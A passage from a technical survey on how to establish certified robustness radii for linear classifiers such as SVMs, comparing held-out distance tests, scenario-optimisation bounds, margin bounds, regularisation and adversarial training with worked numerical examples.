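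Yang and colleagues narrowed the difference between training and test results with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With their most robust method on CIFAR-10, the difference fell from 43 to 26 points, mostly because the result on training images fell by 12 points. The result on test images rose by only 4. The difference between training and test margins can therefore shrink without a larger margin on new data.

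More training data improves robustness, but slowly. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The highest accuracy they report under attack, without certificates, is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million computer-generated images.

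## Methods for a radius that holds on new data

A user who needs a radius for a particular linear classifier can measure it on points the classifier has not seen, or derive it from the training data with a theorem that allows for the effect of fitting. Both kinds of guarantee have to exempt a small share of new points, because any sample can miss a rare region.

### Distances on held-out points

The first method requires m labelled points that played no part in training. The user fixes the boundary, computes the signed distance of each held-out point, sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest as the radius. For any share ε, the probability that coverage at this radius is below 1 − ε is at most

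Σ C(m, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

This is the chance of fewer than k heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Let q be the ε-quantile of the distances for new points. A radius of at most q has coverage of at least 1 − ε. The k-th smallest held-out distance exceeds q only if fewer than k of the m held-out distances are at or below q, and each is at or below q with probability at least ε.

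For k = 1, the sum is (1 − ε)^m. Hanneke and Kontorovich prove the same inequality for the largest length among n random points, and their proof also covers distributions in which values repeat.

With m = 300 and ε = 0.01, the probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The smallest of 300 held-out distances is therefore a radius with at least 99% coverage, at 95% confidence. The same holds for a radius chosen in advance if none of the 300 distances is smaller than it. If three are smaller, the supported coverage drops to 97.4%. A user who needs only 95% coverage can use the ninth smallest distance instead.

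In the example with first coordinates of ±6, the SVM trained on 50 points had a sample margin of 7.4, but its true radius at 99% coverage was 3.5. The smallest of 300 held-out distances would typically be about 3.2. The method therefore gives a radius about 0.3 below the true one to allow for chance, and it avoids the overestimate of 3.9 that comes from using the sample margin as the radius.

Supporting 95% coverage with the smallest distance requires 59 held-out points, while 99% requires 299 and 99.9% requires 2,995. These numbers don't depend on the dimension, the size of the training set or how the classifier was trained. For a nonlinear classifier, a certified radius can replace the exact distance, with the radius set to 0 for misclassified points.

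Holding out points can greatly reduce the radius when data are scarce. Suppose 1,000 labelled points are available from the two Gaussian classes with means four standard deviations apart in 1,000 dimensions. An SVM trained on all of them has a radius of 0.20 at 90% coverage, but no points are left to establish it. Training on half of them lowers the radius to 0.11. To guarantee 90% coverage with the other 500 points, the user must take the 39th smallest distance, which is typically about −0.03, so the split leaves no usable radius.

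The guarantee depends on several conditions, and ordinary practice often violates them:

- **The classifier must be fixed first.** If the user compares 20 classifiers on the held-out points and keeps the best, each comparison may fail with a probability of only 0.05/20. Guaranteeing 99% coverage then takes 597 points instead of 299.
- **The radius needs a rule set in advance.** A user who looks at all the distances before choosing a radius needs a bound that holds for every radius at once. With 300 points, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives one by subtracting 7 percentage points from the observed coverage.
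- **The points must be independent.** If 300 scans come from 30 patients and each patient's scans are nearly identical, they support about 90% coverage, as 30 points would.
- **The population must stay the same.** If 5% of later inputs come from elsewhere and all of them fail, coverage of 99% becomes 94%.

Guaranteeing 99% coverage for the smaller class alone requires 299 held-out points from that class. A random sample of 300 film reviews from the data Lyu and colleagues used would include only about six negative reviews.

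Label errors usually make the method too cautious, because a correctly classified point with the wrong label has a negative distance. If 1% of labels are wrong, about 95% of samples of 300 contain at least one such point, which usually makes the smallest distance useless. Using a higher-ranked distance avoids this but lowers the coverage the method can support.

### The scenario approach

Engineers developed the scenario approach for designs that must work under uncertain conditions. They sample conditions, find the best design that works under all of them, and bound the probability that it will fail under a new one. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents software for such problems and reviews the theory, which does not require knowing the distribution of conditions.

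A hard-margin SVM fits this description because each training point imposes one constraint on the d + 1 decision variables in w and b. A new point violates its constraint when it falls inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, so the probability of a violation is the robust loss at radius γ̂.

Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that for a convex problem with d + 1 decision variables, the probability that this robust loss exceeds ε is at most

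Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to d.

The exchange identity gives the average share of new points inside the margin, and this formula bounds that share for a single sample with stated confidence. It is the held-out formula with m = n and k = d + 1, so the n training points give the same coverage bound at γ̂ as n fresh points would at their (d + 1)-th smallest distance.

For d = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected robust loss at γ̂ is at most 11/1,001, or 1.1%. The formula gives an upper limit of about 1.7% at 95% confidence, which rises only to 3.4% at 99.9999%.

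An overstated margin can therefore be a valid radius if it is reported with the share of new points it covers. In the one-dimensional example with a true margin of 0.1, 100 random training points give a typical sample margin of 0.118. No boundary achieves a radius of 0.118 on the whole population, but the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that at least 95.3% of new points lie at least that far from the fitted boundary.

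The formula gives no information once d reaches n, because the sum then includes every possible outcome and equals 1. For 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions, a better formula would hardly help, because 99% of new points in the Gaussian example at this ratio do fall inside the sample margin. The formula can still be loose when there are more samples than dimensions. For 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, it allows a robust loss of about 53%, while the loss in the Gaussian example is 30%.

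The classical theorem also requires the problem to be convex, to have a unique solution and to be feasible for every possible sample, according to *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013). For a hard-margin SVM, feasibility means that every possible sample must be separable, which fails if the classes overlap.

### Counting the points that determine the boundary

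A later version of the theory replaces d + 1 with the number of training points that actually determine the solution. Let k be the size of the smallest set of training points that reproduces the boundary and from which no point can be removed without changing it. Let X be the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability ε. Rearranged, the equation that Wooding and colleagues give for the upper limit ε at confidence 1 − δ is

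n · ε · P(X = k) = δ · P(X > k).

For 1,000 training points and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.4% if k = 5, 2.3% if k = 11 and 3.6% if k = 20. In ten dimensions k can't exceed 11, and if all 11 support vectors are needed, the classical formula gives a better limit of 1.7%. For a given k, the limit based on k doesn't depend on the dimension, so an SVM in 5,000 dimensions with only 20 support vectors also has a limit of 3.6%.

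High-dimensional fits rarely have so few support vectors. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, about 48% of the training points are support vectors, and the limit is 53%. If every training point is needed, the limit is 100%.

Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, extend the method to soft-margin SVMs, so the sample no longer has to be separable. They count the training points that lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. From this count, s, they compute lower and upper limits on the share of new points that fall inside the margin. The limits hold together with probability at least 1 − 3δ, and both approach s/n as n grows.

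For n = 2,000, s = 105 and δ = 0.0001, the limits are 3.2% and 8%. A soft-margin SVM with 105 such points therefore has coverage between 92% and 96.8% at radius 1/‖w‖, at 99.97% confidence. The share of training points strictly inside the margin is not a suitable estimate, because the optimisation moves the boundary until some points lie exactly on its edges.

The factor 3 comes from samples with a degenerate fit. For instance, if all the training labels are the same, w is 0 and any single training point reproduces the solution, so the count is ambiguous. Campi and Garatti prove the theorem for slightly perturbed problems and let the perturbation shrink to zero. They also assume that no hyperplane contains a positive share of the population. This assumption can fail for data with only a few possible values.

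They tested the same limits on a regression method related to the SVM. They drew 200 samples of 2,000 points each from a noisy curve, fitted the method to each sample and measured each fit's failure rate on 10,000 new points. All 200 failure rates lay within the predicted limits.

They also compared 15 penalty settings in their example before choosing one. For an SVM, each value of C gives a different radius 1/‖w‖ and a different coverage, so a user can choose the trade-off between them. A guarantee for one setting does not cover one chosen from 15, but dividing δ by 15 corrects for this and changes the limits only slightly.

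The upper limit also applies to the error rate, but it can be far above the actual rate. In the Gaussian example with n = d, 48% of new points fall inside the margin, but only 7% are misclassified.

*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines training counts with held-out tests to tighten the bound on the violation probability.

### A bound for every linear boundary at once

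The scenario approach covers only the boundary that solves the optimisation problem, and only at the radius that comes with it. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, bound the robust loss of all linear boundaries simultaneously, however they were found. Take boundaries through the origin, and let sᵢ be the signed distance of training point i, u an upper limit on the length of any input and r a radius fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust loss at radius r is at most

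average of max(0, 2 − sᵢ/r) + 2u/(r√n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The first term is zero if every training point is at least 2r from the boundary. The theorem thus requires twice the distance on the training data that it guarantees on new data. The second term accounts for the boundary having been fitted to the training data. The smaller r is compared with the size of the inputs, the easier it is to find a boundary at a distance of r from random points.

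Suppose all training points are at least 2r from the boundary and u = 4r. With 1,000 samples, the limit on the robust loss is 29% at 95% confidence, and lowering it to 5% takes about 34,000 samples. The scenario formula for ten dimensions gives a limit of 1.7% with 1,000 samples, for a radius equal to the full sample margin instead of half of it. Its limit also falls faster as the number of samples n grows, like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

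The bound does not depend directly on the dimension, and it allows the classes to overlap. But it gives no guarantee when the margin comes entirely from noise. In that case, γ̂ is about σ√(d/n) and the inputs have length σ√d, so at r = γ̂/2 the second term is 4 for any n and d.

Bertolace and colleagues also derive a training method that minimises the first term by linear programming, but their simplified guarantee for it is vacuous. They scale every input coordinate to between −1 and 1, limit the absolute weights to a total of 1 and set the attack radius to 1. Under these limits y(w·x) cannot exceed 1, so the first term is at least 1. The simplified formula adds another 1, which puts the bound above 1, the largest value a robust loss can take.

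The method may still be useful without that guarantee. In tests on handwritten 3s and 8s, it was more accurate under deliberate attacks than the other adversarial training methods. But under random shifts of up to 0.2, its robustness score was 86%, compared with 97% for ordinary training. On photographs of cats and dogs, with shifts limited to 0.05, it scored 61% and ordinary training scored 52%. These results compare training methods and don't test the bound.

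### What a margin bound establishes

The overstated margin γ̂ appears in Hanneke and Kontorovich's error bound, (648/n) · (R²/γ̂² + log(1/δ)), where R is the length of the longest training point. The bound still holds because its proof does not use γ̂ as an estimate of the true margin γ.

The proof imagines drawing n + ℓ points and training on n of them. The probability that the SVM misclassifies all ℓ remaining points is the average of its error rate raised to the power ℓ. Since all the points are exchangeable, this equals the expected number of ways to choose ℓ points that the SVM trained on the others misclassifies, divided by the number of ways to choose any ℓ points. (New points longer than R need a separate argument, which is the one for the smallest held-out distance.)

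A geometric argument limits how many such choices there can be. Each point used in training has y(w·x) ≥ 1, while each misclassified point has y(w·x) ≤ 0, so two different choices produce different weight vectors. Since ‖w‖ = 1/γ̂, a wide sample margin means short weight vectors, and only a few of these can differ by this much. If R²/γ̂² ≤ K, at most e^(8K + 2ℓ) choices are possible. A high error rate would produce more choices than that, so it is unlikely to occur together with a wide sample margin.

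The theorem gives no radius. Its argument relies on the difference between y(w·x) = 1 and y(w·x) = 0. For correctly classified points closer than r to the boundary, the guaranteed difference is only 1 − r/γ̂, which falls to zero when r equals the sample margin γ̂.

The bound is vacuous unless n exceeds 648 · (R²/γ̂² + log(1/δ)). Because R is never smaller than γ̂, the bound needs at least 2,590 samples at 95% confidence, even for the widest possible margin. When the margin comes purely from noise, R²/γ̂² is about n, and the bound is above 648 at every sample size. The scenario formula, by contrast, limits the error rate to 1.7% with 1,000 points in ten dimensions.

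*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) had proved a bound of the same form, without an explicit constant, for boundaries that need not pass through the origin. It also cites a result that, for separable data with inputs of length 1, no learning algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below the order of min(d, 1/γ²)/n. So a better proof could reduce the constant 648 but could not, in general, improve the dependence on the margin. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) covers the related case in which some training points lie inside the margin.

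### Regularisation and the average margin

A different training method may produce a boundary with a larger radius on new data. Stronger regularisation (a larger penalty on ‖w‖ in a soft-margin SVM) makes more points influence the boundary. In the limit, when the classes are equal in size, w points along the difference between the class means.

*Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers* (Olfat and Aswani, 2018) gives an example in which the points nearest the boundary lead an SVM to a poor separator. Half the population lies at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), with the sign of the first coordinate as the label. The other half lies at (1, 2) or (1, −2) for the positive class and at the mirror images for the negative. The vertical line x₁ = 0 has a true margin of 1. If all the nearby points in a small sample are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the hard-margin SVM tilts its boundary to separate them more widely.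 Its sample margin is 2.24, but it misclassifies the unseen quarter of the population at (1, −2) and (−1, 2).

The method rewards a large average signed score, y(w·x), in addition to the usual margin. The distant points then move the boundary back towards the vertical. In this example, the new boundary classifies the whole population correctly, with every point at least 0.63 away from it. For radii between 1.34 and 2.24, however, its robust loss is 50%, compared with 25% for the SVM. In the proof, the strength of the reward depends on the sample and is zero when the sample contains both kinds of nearby points, so the example shows that an improvement is possible but does not provide a general rule.

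In the ±6 example, the average helps very little. The difference between the class means contains about as much noise as the SVM's direction, and the average new point lies 4.8 from the resulting boundary instead of 4.9.

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found a clearer benefit for shifts limited in each coordinate. They used 1,000 Gaussian samples in 8,000 dimensions, each labelled by the sign of its first coordinate. They trained logistic regression against shifts of up to 0.1 per coordinate and varied the penalty on ‖w‖. As the penalty approaches zero, the fit approaches the boundary with the largest margin on the shifted training points.

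Reducing the penalty kept widening this margin even after the classifier was correct on every attacked training point, but it raised both the error rate and the robust loss on new points. Stopping training early had much the same benefit as a penalty. Donhauser and colleagues ruled out wrong labels as the cause. Some training shifts in effect mislabeled about 8% of the points by moving them across the true boundary, but the result was similar when they allowed only shifts that keep the true label. They also derived formulas that predict the benefit in the limit of large n and d.

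The simulations suggest an explanation. In high dimensions the training points are nearly orthogonal, so raising the smallest distance from these points to the boundary requires small weights on many coordinates. The effects of shifts limited in each coordinate can then add up across all these weights. A penalised fit emphasises the average distance more and concentrates its weight on fewer coordinates. The true boundary has a large average distance to the training points but a small minimum distance.

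In one experiment, flipping some training labels reduced the robust loss of unpenalised training, because the data were no longer separable and the fit could not maximise the margin. The best penalty still performed better, and the researchers do not recommend adding wrong labels. They chose that penalty using the population's robust loss, which a practitioner would have to estimate on validation data. The points used to choose the penalty can't then serve as held-out points.

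### Adversarial training with few samples

Adversarial training against Euclidean shifts does not change a hard-margin SVM's boundary. The worst shift of length r reduces every training point's signed distance by r, whatever the boundary's direction, so the same boundary still maximizes the smallest distance, provided r is below γ̂. With a soft margin, the shifts act as an additional penalty on ‖w‖. Olfat and Aswani prove that adversarial training does not improve on the standard SVM in their example either.

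Other shifts do change the boundary, sometimes for the worse. Clarysse and colleagues consider shifts of the first coordinate, which carries the signal in the ±6 model. Training against shifts of up to t is equivalent to fitting an SVM to points whose first coordinates are ±(6 − t). The noise coordinates stay the same, so their relative weight in the fit increases. With a noise margin of γ̃, the robust loss against shifts of up to r is

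Φ(−(6 − t)(6 − r)/γ̃).

Their Theorem 3.1 shows that when n < d − 1, this loss strictly increases with t for any r below 6. With 50 points in 1,000 dimensions, training against shifts of up to 4.5 raises the robust loss at r = 4.5 from 2% to 30% and the ordinary error rate from practically 0 to 2%.

This result depends on the direction of the shifts. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.5, an attack on the ordinary SVM succeeds on nearly every new point, because the small weights on the noise coordinates add up. Training against these shifts uses a noise coordinate only if the average of its product with the label over the 50 training points exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. In about two thirds of training sets, no noise coordinate meets this condition, and training returns exactly the best boundary, x₁ = 0.

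The following values apply to the same population and the same 50 training points, with equal limits in training and testing.

| Allowed shifts | Effect of adversarial training on the boundary | Robust loss, ordinary training | Robust loss, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only, up to 4.5 | Tilts further towards the noise | 2% | 30% |
| Sum of absolute changes up to 4.5 | Tilts further towards the noise | 2% | 30% |
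| Euclidean length up to 4.5 | None | 27% | 27% |
| Each coordinate up to 0.5 | Usually moves to x₁ = 0 | almost 100% | usually 0% |

The first two rows agree because the worst shift with a limited sum changes only the first coordinate, which has the largest weight. Clarysse and colleagues prove this case as a corollary.

They also tested image classifiers with attacks aimed at the object. For the Waterbirds data, they pasted pictures of land birds and water birds onto random backgrounds. The attack darkened or brightened only the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust loss when the network had fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when it had more. When the attack added motion blur to the bird, adversarial training hurt with 20 images but helped with 50.

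On CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack blacked out a 2-by-2-pixel square at the most damaging position. Adversarial training also increased the robust loss here with few samples and reduced it with many. In the small Waterbirds samples, the adversarially trained networks changed their predictions slightly less often under attack but made many more errors on unaltered images. Stopping training early did not remove the problem.

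The linear theorem explains why adversarial training hurts with few samples, but not why it helps with many. In the ±6 model, standard and adversarial training both recover the boundary x₁ = 0 once the noise coordinates can no longer separate the classes, so adversarial training against shifts of the first coordinate never has an advantage. The thresholds of 50 and 200 images are specific to particular attacks and a pretrained network.

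Neither regularisation nor adversarial training guarantees a radius, so a user of either method still needs held-out points or a bound that applies to the resulting boundary.

| Method | Data needed | Exact claim | Failure condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest held-out distance | 299 labelled points not used in training | At 95% confidence, at least 99% of new points lie at least this far from the boundary on the correct side | Dependent points, a changed population, or a classifier chosen on the same points |
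| Scenario formula with d + 1 variables | Training data, with n well above d | At the chosen confidence, the robust loss at γ̂ is at most ε | Non-separable samples are possible, or d ≥ n |
| Scenario count for soft margins (Campi and Garatti) | Training data | With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the robust loss at 1/‖w‖ lies between two limits around s/n | Uninformative if almost all points are on or inside the margin; invalid if C was chosen by comparison without correcting δ |
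| Bound for all linear boundaries (Bertolace and colleagues) | Training data and a limit u on input length | With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust loss at r is at most the three-term sum | Vacuous if 2u/r is √n or more |
| Margin bound (Hanneke and Kontorovich) | Separable training data, boundary through the origin | With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most (648/n)(R²/γ̂² + log(1/δ)) | Vacuous for small n or pure noise margins; gives no radius |
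| Regularisation | Training data, plus validation data to choose the penalty | None by itself | The closest points and the average point are equally noisy |
| Adversarial training | Training data and a description of the expected shifts | None by itself | Few samples and shifts aimed at the signal |
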